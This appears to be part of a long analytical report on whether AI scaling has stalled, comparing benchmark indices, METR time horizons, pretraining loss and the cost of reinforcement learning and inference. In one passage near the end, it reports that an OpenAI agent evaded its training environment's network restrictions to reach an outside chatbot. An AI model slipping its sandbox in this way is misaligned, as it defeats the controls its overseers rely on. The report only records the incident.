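Epoch also tried four ways of choosing the data, including one that used only the main numbered releases of three companies, and its broad conclusions did not change.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study leaves unclear whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Epoch also chose its candidate trends after reasoning models were known to have done well, and testing on unseen scores cannot correct for that hindsight.

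Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Epoch suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning has not targeted the benchmark's conditions, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This is plausible, but the series also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

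The exception matters because the other three measures are so similar. They mostly test programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because software can check the answers. Their accelerations are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence about general ability. They do bear on whether scaling has hit a wall, because they show that at least one way of using more computation was improving performance on some tasks.

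### METR's time horizon

METR's first set of tasks, released in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months for the frontier time horizon between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) revised the tasks in January. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. For the period since 2024, however, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The change in tasks alone raised estimated growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year. A similar revision that lengthened the doubling time could easily be mistaken for a slowdown. Epoch AI also found a break in the time-horizon series in October 2024, when growth accelerated by 40%.

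The series is becoming harder to extend. In a February progress report, METR (2026) said that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing one 100-hour task would take about 400 hours of skilled work, and some attempts would fail.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the update, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment.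 For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian, described earlier, is one outside check on the trend. They found a flat stretch in task difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, but they do not dispute the exponential growth. Their statistical model could not have built in a trend, because it does not use release dates. The flat stretch mainly affects systems from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, where a new wall would show, their curves and METR's nearly coincide.

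The other check concerns how long the tasks take humans. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it rests on a few attempts or, for 29% of the tasks, on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

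If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are all too short by the same factor, every time horizon is too short by that factor, and the trend line on a logarithmic chart shifts down without changing slope. The slope is wrong only if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests this could have happened if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, though METR's public data isn't enough to check. These people would have finished faster than typical workers, so METR would have underestimated how long the longest tasks take and therefore how fast AI is progressing.

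A stable trend on METR's tasks may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap alone is not evidence of a wall, because messy work could be harder for models at every date. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October, which is more relevant. But four months is a short time, and staff probably give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

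### One speed-up per laboratory

The frontier is the best score from any lab, so its shape depends on which lab is leading. In the hypothetical example below, each lab's progress speeds up once, after year 1 for lab A and after year 2 for lab B.

| Year | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Frontier | Frontier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 106 | 108 | 108 | 8 |
| 2 | 118 | 116 | 118 | 10 |
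| 3 | 130 | 132 | 132 | 14 |
| 4 | 142 | 148 | 148 | 16 |

The frontier's gain grows every year, as if progress were continually accelerating. Each laboratory doubled its pace exactly once.

nostalgebraist argues that something like this happened. OpenAI sped up in 2024, overtook its rivals and, for a time, practically was the frontier. Anthropic showed no such change in 2024 but sped up in late 2025. It had been improving somewhat faster than OpenAI before either break, so after its own break it caught up and took over the lead. Scores from Epoch AI allow a rough check, using only the first and last model of each period.

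| Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 points a year (GPT-4 to GPT-4o, March 2023 to May 2024) | 16 points a year (o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, September 2024 to April 2026) |
| Anthropic | 13 points a year (Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, February 2024 to September 2025) | 22 points a year (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, September 2025 to June 2026) |

The dates fit nostalgebraist's account well, but the size of OpenAI's change does not, because nostalgebraist puts both speed-ups at about twofold. However, GPT-4 was far ahead of its time, so starting from it makes OpenAI's earlier progress look unusually slow.

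Anthropic's break can be read in more than one way. METR estimated that the company's pace since October 2025 was roughly double that of the previous 19 months, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. dprkay redrew the chart with different selections of models and found that a jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the points quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). Two unreleased models shared dates with public ones, which dprkay takes as a sign that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the unreleased models add little independent evidence.

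One company can slow down while the frontier keeps advancing. Between February and August 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by only 2.6 points, from 141.8 to 144.4. Anyone following that company alone might have suspected that its methods had reached their limit. But OpenAI's best score rose from 142.7 to 150.0 over the same period, so the frontier had no such slowdown. The frontier can also stay flat while some companies keep improving. If the leader stalls, the frontier doesn't move until a rival overtakes it, even if that rival never slowed down.

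Separate curves for each company, ideally plotted against compute, are much better evidence of a scaling limit than a single curve of the best scores from any company. A limit on scaling itself should affect every company that relies on the same method at roughly the same amount of compute, whereas a failed training run or a late change of strategy affects only one.

### Why the loss broke when the scores did not

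Neither the ECI nor METR's index shows the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss. METR proposed in its 5 December note that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll reports that both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. A better base model and better use of tokens can therefore each raise the score, while the loss reflects only the base model.

OpenAI's models show how far the two measures can diverge. The table combines the published losses with Epoch AI's ECI scores and the November score of about 174.

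| Comparison | Change in loss | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | −0.002 | +18 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | −0.028 | +9 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | −0.141 | about +27 |

Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, as do GPT-4o and o3, yet GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version, scores 143.6. If it shares GPT-5.5's base model and does little reasoning before it answers, about 15 of the 21 points between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 came from using more output tokens. This is what one would expect if METR is right.

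The hypothesis, however, requires gains from better token use to have slowed at about the time that gains from lower loss sped up, since the total kept rising in a nearly straight line. OpenAI could have caused that by moving researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The conversion from loss to score is also uncertain. If each point of loss reduction raised the score as much as it seemed to for GPT-4.5, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 44 points to the score, even with no gain from token use. The actual increase was 27. Some of GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o probably came from better post-training, and the recent fall in loss on OpenAI's code may overstate how much the models improved at everything else.

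Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI's scores sped up only modestly. They rose by 12 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by about 19 in the following 11 months. An increase from roughly 13 points a year to 20 could be hard to see in a noisy index that covers many companies. It would also weaken nostalgebraist's argument, since OpenAI would then have sped up twice.

If METR's explanation is correct, one source of progress weakened in 2026 without visibly affecting overall scores. The reverse happened earlier, when pretraining at OpenAI stalled and reasoning raised the scores. To tell whether one method has hit a wall, researchers would have to test it separately, for example by scoring models with a small, fixed limit on output tokens.

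### If an index goes flat

The top ECI score has stalled before. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. OpenAI had pulled far ahead, and its rivals spent the year catching up. Ten months after Claude 3 Opus, o1 scored 142.7. Rapid progress can therefore follow a year of almost no progress at the frontier, though this recovery came largely from a new method.

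A flat index might also mean that the tests have become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, on which scores have little room left to rise. It also cites MMLU's harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. An index built from many tests avoids such ceilings only while some of the tests are still hard for the best models. METR's suite has the same problem once models can complete its longest tasks.

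If the scores of several leading companies instead levelled off for a year or more on tests where much higher scores were still possible, that would be strong evidence against steady scaling. It would mean that developers' combined methods, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, were no longer improving results on those tasks at the old rate. It would not show whether developers had stopped adding compute or whether the added compute had stopped helping. A rising index likewise doesn't show whether any one method is still working, as OpenAI's flat losses in 2024 and 2025 showed.

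A short lull would mean very little at present, because the record of 174 is so far above the trend that the index could go all spring without a new one and still be on schedule. At 14 points a year, Epoch's trend line will not reach 174 until about April 2027, and the lower edge of its 90% interval not until about August.

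## What a dollar buys in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

OpenAI's pretraining loss may have stalled between 2023 and late 2025 because bigger runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Or bigger runs may have worked as well as before, but the company spent its money on reinforcement learning (RL) because it offered more improvement per dollar. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes such a shift. Apart from GPT-4.5, which used ten times more compute and was then retired, developers made little further progress in scaling up pretraining. They instead gave existing base models large amounts of RL.

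To choose between these explanations, we need to measure pretraining, RL and inference in a common unit, and money works for all three. Pretraining loss doesn't account for RL, and training compute leaves out inference, which costs money every time the model answers.

### Marginal gain per dollar

A method's marginal gain per dollar is the improvement a developer gets from spending one more dollar on it, given what the developer already spends. Suppose a company has $100 million and its model's score follows this invented formula:

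score = 10 × log₁₀(P) + 8 × log₁₀(R)

P is spending on pretraining and R is spending on RL, both in millions of dollars. Each tenfold increase in P adds 10 points, and each tenfold increase in R adds 8.

| Spending on pretraining | Spending on RL | Score | Gain from $1 million more pretraining | Gain from $1 million more RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 million | $1 million | 20.0 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| $56 million | $44 million | 30.6 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

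In the first row, a tenfold increase in spending adds fewer points in RL than in pretraining, but an extra dollar adds about 55 times more in RL because the company has spent so little on it. Moving $43 million from pretraining to RL raises the score by more than 10 points on the same total budget. Pretraining's contribution falls from 20.0 points to 17.5, so someone who tracked only the base model would see it get worse even though its scaling law hadn't changed.

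The same move can hide a real wall. If pretraining spending above $50 million achieves nothing, the model scores 30.1 after the move instead of 30.6, a difference outsiders could easily miss.

Inference complicates the comparison because its cost depends on how much people use the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to make up for it. For a model with $100 million of training and $2 million of lifetime inference, this trade cuts the total from $102 million to about $60 million. If heavier use would bring lifetime inference to $100 million without the trade, making it raises the total from $200 million to about $2.5 billion.

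Inference cannot replace training indefinitely either. MIRI finds that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The best public evidence that gains moved away from pretraining is a set of figures Kaplan published with Anthropic's loss curve. He paired the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The values below come from 机器之心.

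| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Scores rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 and by 10.5 across the three Claude models, with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are on different scales. Their scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

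GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. But o3 had large-scale RL for reasoning and GPT-4.5 did not, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for judging pretraining. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

Scores on Epoch AI's public index are slightly different, with GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and o3 18 points above GPT-4o. If the benefits of lower loss and RL are additive, a model with GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's RL should score about 156. OpenAI later released a similar model, GPT-5.5, which has roughly the same loss as GPT-4.5 and scores 158.7. GPT-5.5 also benefited from another year of work on RL, so the match is only suggestive, but it gives no sign that RL makes better pretraining worthless.

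The gains outside pretraining began before reasoning models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were 4 to 8 times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. It attributes this to cheaper steps, such as finishing training on higher-quality text, tuning on synthetic instructions and learning from human and AI preferences.

Open models follow a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code, so a growing share of code in the training text is unlikely to explain it.

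None of these figures includes a price. OpenAI has not published what it spent on RL for o1 and o3, or how much inference compute each model used on the tests. The figures also leave out the cost of failed runs, small experiments and building RL environments, which are the tasks and automatic graders that a model trains on. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to 机器之心.

A rough guess shows how much the missing figures for RL compute matter. If the compute used for GPT-4 is one unit, GPT-4.5 used about nine units more and scored 10 points above GPT-4o, a gain of 1.1 points per extra unit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1. If o1's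 RL took 3.75% of a unit, it added about 410 points per unit, and the step from o1 to o3 added about 19 points per extra unit.

If that guess is right, the return on RL fell by a factor of more than 20 in one step but was still far above the return on pretraining. If o1's RL instead took 65% of a unit, the return on the step to o3 was no better than the return on GPT-4.5's extra pretraining. The calculation also leaves out the extra cost of using o1 and o3, which need longer answers.

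### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Researchers have a much shorter record of scaling laws for RL than for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues ran the first large study, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems that software could grade. After every 100 training steps they gave it 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the average pass rate. They described the results with an S-curve:

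R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With B = 1, for example, a model reaches 50% of its total gain at C_mid, 67% at twice that compute, 89% at 8 times and 94% at 16 times. Doubling compute from 8 to 16 times C_mid adds less than a third as much as doubling it from 1 to 2 times and costs eight times as much, so the gain per dollar is about 25 times smaller.

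The team tested its formula by fitting a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continuing the run to 100,000. The pass rate closely followed the forecast. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also followed its curve when the team extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one setup, the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it computed slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of the final recipe varied by only about 0.02, so noise is unlikely to explain the increase. A developer who hadn't noticed the mismatch might have taken 0.52 to be the limit of RL on these problems.

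Cheap experiments can also lead developers to choose the wrong training recipe. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling. Larger batches of problems had a similar effect. A developer who compared gains per dollar only at the start of training would have rejected both changes.

The study also suggests that pretraining and RL are partly complements. Llama 4 Scout passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute, so part of the benefit of a better base model is that RL later takes less compute to reach the same performance.

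These curves are weaker evidence than the best pretraining forecasts. They extrapolate by a factor of two or three, while the forecast of GPT-4's loss extrapolated by a factor of 10,000. Their validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the validation score kept rising, so the validation score alone would not have revealed this task wall.

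Later work questions whether researchers can measure the ceiling at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a law in which every doubling of RL compute adds the same amount:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

where b is the slope and C_ref a reference amount of compute. Both laws fitted the observed results almost perfectly. The plateau that separates them appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most RL runs. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics but less so for coding and planning. As with the irreducible loss in pretraining, a curve can fit well and still say little about where progress will stop.

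### Ord's case that RL is expensive

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) delivers poor returns and that most of its benefit comes from making models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains where the estimate comes from. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. About 100 times more inference compute raised the score from 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference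 compute. Ord found broadly consistent results in later data on o3 and GPT-5.

The figure of 10,000 is very approximate. With unrounded AIME scores, RL gains 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute and inference gains 60, which gives a factor of about 4,300. Measuring improvement in the odds of a correct answer gives about 11,000. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the charts have few data points. A better algorithm can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe rose more than twice as steeply as a common older one, though with far less compute than OpenAI used.

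Ord's ratio compares multiples of compute, but the same multiple costs less when the starting bill is small. Suppose RL costs $1 million and inference costs $10 million over a model's life. A hundredfold increase would add $99 million for RL and $990 million for inference. Even if RL brought only half the gain, it would bring five times as much per dollar. Once the RL bill reached $1 billion, another hundredfold increase would add $99 billion, and RL would no longer have this advantage. Ord also attributes the impressive early gains to RL's very low starting point, and he expects further increases of that size to become impractical soon.

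Ord also tried to separate what RL teaches a model from what longer reasoning adds. In an example from *How well does RL scale?*, an online version of his essay, RL improved results somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning. It improved them much more by letting the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord attributes to inference 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 92% of the gain on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice contest problems.

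RL is still necessary, because without it the base model could not have used the extra tokens well. But those shares mean that a developer who counts only the training bill will overestimate RL's gain per dollar.

Epoch AI accepts much of this but doubts that the high cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

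Epoch warns that its trend may be too optimistic, since small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in practice. The trend is also only a partial answer to Ord's worry, because it tracks how fast an existing ability gets cheaper. The next new ability could still cost more at first than the last one did.

### Redwood's reply on longer tasks

Ord recognises that a model that completes longer tasks will naturally use more tokens. If agents complete tasks that are three times as long each year and cost three times as much to run, their cost relative to human labour stays the same. Ord is concerned that costs may be growing faster than task length.

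Larger tasks use more compute, but Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this mostly isn't inference scaling. Redwood, an AI safety research group, reserves that term for cases where a model spends more as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. It expects each model's cost to rise in proportion to task length, as a person's does, up to some length. Beyond that, extra tokens help less and less. A better model can complete longer tasks before reaching that point, at the same fraction of human cost.

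If Redwood is right, developers could repeat such gains without making AI labour less competitive, whereas gains from spending a larger fraction of human cost must stop near human cost. Redwood's charts use made-up data, and it only "suspects" that most progress in 2025 was repeatable. It excepts some advances, such as gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

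A LessWrong analysis, which credits Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt for the idea, tested the argument on METR's public data. It divided the cost of each successful model attempt by what a person would have cost. On tasks near their 50% time horizons, the leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and that share did not rise as horizons grew.

The analyst also tested spending caps, counting a success only if the model stayed under the cap. The time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of what a human would cost. If higher spending per task had driven the progress, the tight cap should have slowed it considerably.

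According to the analysis, Ord found much higher costs because he divided the spending limit a model needed to reach its time horizon by the length of that horizon. The limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model completes, which can be several times longer than its horizon. GPT-5 needed a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of between one and two hours, but its median cost on successful tasks of that length was $1.29.

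The 3% figure understates the full cost because it leaves out failed attempts. If a model fails once for every success and each failure costs five times as much as a success, the total is 18% of human cost. The analyst estimated costs from token counts and list prices, and METR had run different models with different supporting software. Errors from these sources could easily shift the overall cost estimates, but they would have to grow steadily with each new model to hide a rising trend. At least on tasks like METR's, Redwood's account fits the data better than Ord's.

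If a success costs 3% of what it would cost with human labor, developers could raise spending per success about 33-fold before matching the human cost. MIRI's plateaus suggest that the last part of that increase would add little.

### Was RL a one-time boost?

Even if inference stays affordable, RL may have sped up progress only temporarily. A LessWrong commenter argued that companies were rapidly scaling up methods that are expensive to scale, but from very low baselines. While RL spending is a small part of the budget, a developer can increase it tenfold without raising the total much. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

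The table applies the invented formula from the start of this section to a company whose budget triples every year. RL spending grows tenfold each year until year 3, after which RL's share stays constant.

| Year | Total budget | RL spending | RL's share | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $1 million | 1% | 20.0 | – |
| 1 | $300 million | $10 million | 3% | 32.6 | 12.7 |
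| 2 | $900 million | $100 million | 11% | 45.0 | 12.4 |
| 3 | $2.7 billion | $1 billion | 37% | 56.3 | 11.3 |
| 4 | $8.1 billion | $3 billion | 37% | 64.9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | $24.3 billion | $9 billion | 37% | 73.5 | 8.6 |

After the first year, progress slows by about a third, even though each tenfold increase in spending on pretraining or RL still adds the same number of points. Because RL spending is still growing, progress remains faster than it was before the boost, when pretraining alone would have added 4.8 points a year. On a chart of scores by date, this slowdown could look like the beginning of a wall.

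Some evidence suggests that RL's share has grown this much. If RL compute started at 3.75% of pretraining compute, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the two would be equal after RL grew about 27-fold. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, says that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up RL 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model and used more compute on RL than on pretraining the base model. The source is weak and covers only one company, which has unusual reasons to use a lot of compute on RL because it builds on an existing base model.

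OpenAI's best capability score rose faster in 2026 than in 2025, which counts against the simplest version of the argument. If o1's RL started near 3.75% of pretraining and o3 used ten times as much RL, RL would have caught up with pretraining during 2025, and progress should have slowed by 2026.

But the loss of OpenAI's base models also began to fall quickly in 2026, so pretraining may have taken over as the boost from RL faded. Another LessWrong commenter had predicted a similar shift. They thought post-training had been about 30 times more efficient than pretraining at the margin in 2025, and that the balance would move back if RL scaled worse. A company that spends each dollar where it gains the most would make this shift. But OpenAI might equally have returned to pretraining because it had fixed its earlier problems, so the timing alone does not confirm the argument.

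To confirm this argument, a developer would need to show that its progress slowed soon after RL stopped growing as a share of compute, and that a tenfold increase in RL with the same recipe still brought the usual gain. The evidence would be stronger if several companies slowed down, each after its own share had levelled off. If the gain from a tenfold increase had also shrunk, RL would be approaching a ceiling, which is a different problem and harder to fix with money. The argument would be wrong if scores kept rising as fast as before for a year or more after the share levelled off, without help from faster pretraining or better methods.

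Outsiders cannot yet check any of this at the leading laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. With regular figures that separated pretraining from RL, outsiders could see when RL's share stopped growing. The developers would still have to provide the controlled RL runs.

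## Missing data and confounds that keep the dispute open

Testing for a wall requires knowing how much compute went into each model, which the leading companies rarely disclose. They also say little about their training text, model sizes or failed runs. Outsiders have to guess, and the same release can count as evidence for or against a wall depending on their guesses.

### Estimating compute from outside

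Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to McCandlish's December statement, which IT之家 reported. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates on LessWrong, works backwards from prices, roughly as follows:

1. From a model's price and a guess at the company's profit margin, estimate what the model costs to run.
2. From that cost and a guess at how efficiently the chips work, estimate the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses on each token.
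3. Multiply by a guess at the number of training tokens per active parameter to get the amount of training text.
4. Apply the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

With N active parameters and r training tokens for each, the last step gives

C = 6 × N × (r × N) = 6rN²

Someone who doubles the guess at model size therefore quadruples the estimate of compute.

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. In December, Anthropic issued a correction that put most of its 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov then lowered the estimate, in a reply to backslashN, to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter. The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one but fits the same prices, because Nesov also assumed that Anthropic's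 chips work less efficiently and that it trained with a slower, more precise number format.

McCandlish said that some of the models had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but Anthropic gave no figure for any particular model.

An example shows how much a tenfold error can matter. Under the made-up scaling law from the first section, a model trained with 10 units of compute has a loss of 2.300. Its successor uses 100 units and reaches 2.140, exactly as the law predicts.

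| Outsiders' estimate for the successor | Loss they expect | Actual loss | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 2.300 | 2.140 | The model beat the law by a wide margin |
| 100 units (correct) | 2.140 | 2.140 | The law holds |
| 1,000 units | 2.012 | 2.140 | The model made 56% of the expected gain, so scaling may have hit a wall |

A wrong estimate can also hide a real wall. If the successor had used 1,000 units and still only reached 2.140, anyone who thought it had used 100 would have found nothing unusual.

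As with METR's task times, overestimating every model by the same factor does less harm than an error that changes from one model to the next. Anthropic's correction covers models released in 2026. If estimates for its earlier models were about right, its compute has grown more slowly than outsiders believed, and recent gains were larger for the compute used than they seemed. That weakens one argument for a wall, but it also weakens the use of the 2026 Claude models as proof that enormous training runs are worthwhile.

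Reporting rules may not close this gap. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point for regulation. McCandlish now says that such a threshold could miss some highly capable models. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most developers'. A lower threshold would help with the dispute about scaling only if companies' reported figures were public.

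### Base models, version numbers and failed runs

Even an accurate compute figure is of little use without a result to compare it with. Companies sell their leading models after reinforcement learning and do not release the pretrained versions, so outsiders cannot measure the pretrained models' loss on text they choose. They depend on the loss series that OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish, each measured on private code. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Companies can therefore check their forecasts against their results, but they usually publish neither.

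Version numbers are a poor substitute for compute figures. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Nesov thinks it possible that Claude Opus 5.0 used less than Opus 4.8. Nesov also guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is the Fable 5 base model with more training, not a new one. If these guesses are right, anyone who assumes that a higher version number means a larger scale will draw the wrong conclusions about scaling. For example, they would take a small gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.0 as a failure of scaling and a large gain as a success, even though compute had gone down.

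Unreported failures distort the evidence too. In the earlier illustration, a large run that met its predicted loss reduced the chance of a wall from 25% to 7%, because only 20% of runs would meet their target if there were a wall. That reasoning assumes the developer would also have reported a miss. Suppose instead that it made five independent attempts and announced only a success. If there were a wall, the chance of at least one success would be

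1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

and the announcement would reduce the chance of a wall only to 18%. Outsiders who don't know how many attempts there were cannot tell which figure applies.

Leaks are biased the other way, toward bad news, because a run that goes to plan isn't very newsworthy. The press reports of late 2024 were about delays and disappointments. People who rely on company announcements and people who rely on leaks may therefore see quite different samples of the same training runs.

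A training run can also end for reasons unrelated to scaling. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its training environment's network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to restart the run and planned a new one with more work on alignment. If OpenAI had said nothing, people waiting for the model might have thought the run had failed for technical reasons.

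### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gave outside researchers much better access to data. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR had measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. Someone testing for a wall would need most of the same data, but METR was studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

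Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and most of METR's more informative evidence stayed hidden. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress matter most for the scaling dispute, because without them outsiders cannot tell how much of a rise in scores came from better methods and how much from extra compute.

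METR credited most of the acceleration to AI assistance, but dprkay points to a remark by an Anthropic researcher, identified only as L, who favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation. The published report redacts that factor, so readers can't tell whether it was a single discovery that won't be repeated or something that will keep producing gains. They can assume whichever fits their view of whether progress will slow.

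Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. He may be right, but METR's team did not unanimously agree on the main estimate of a twofold speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3-fold or threefold.

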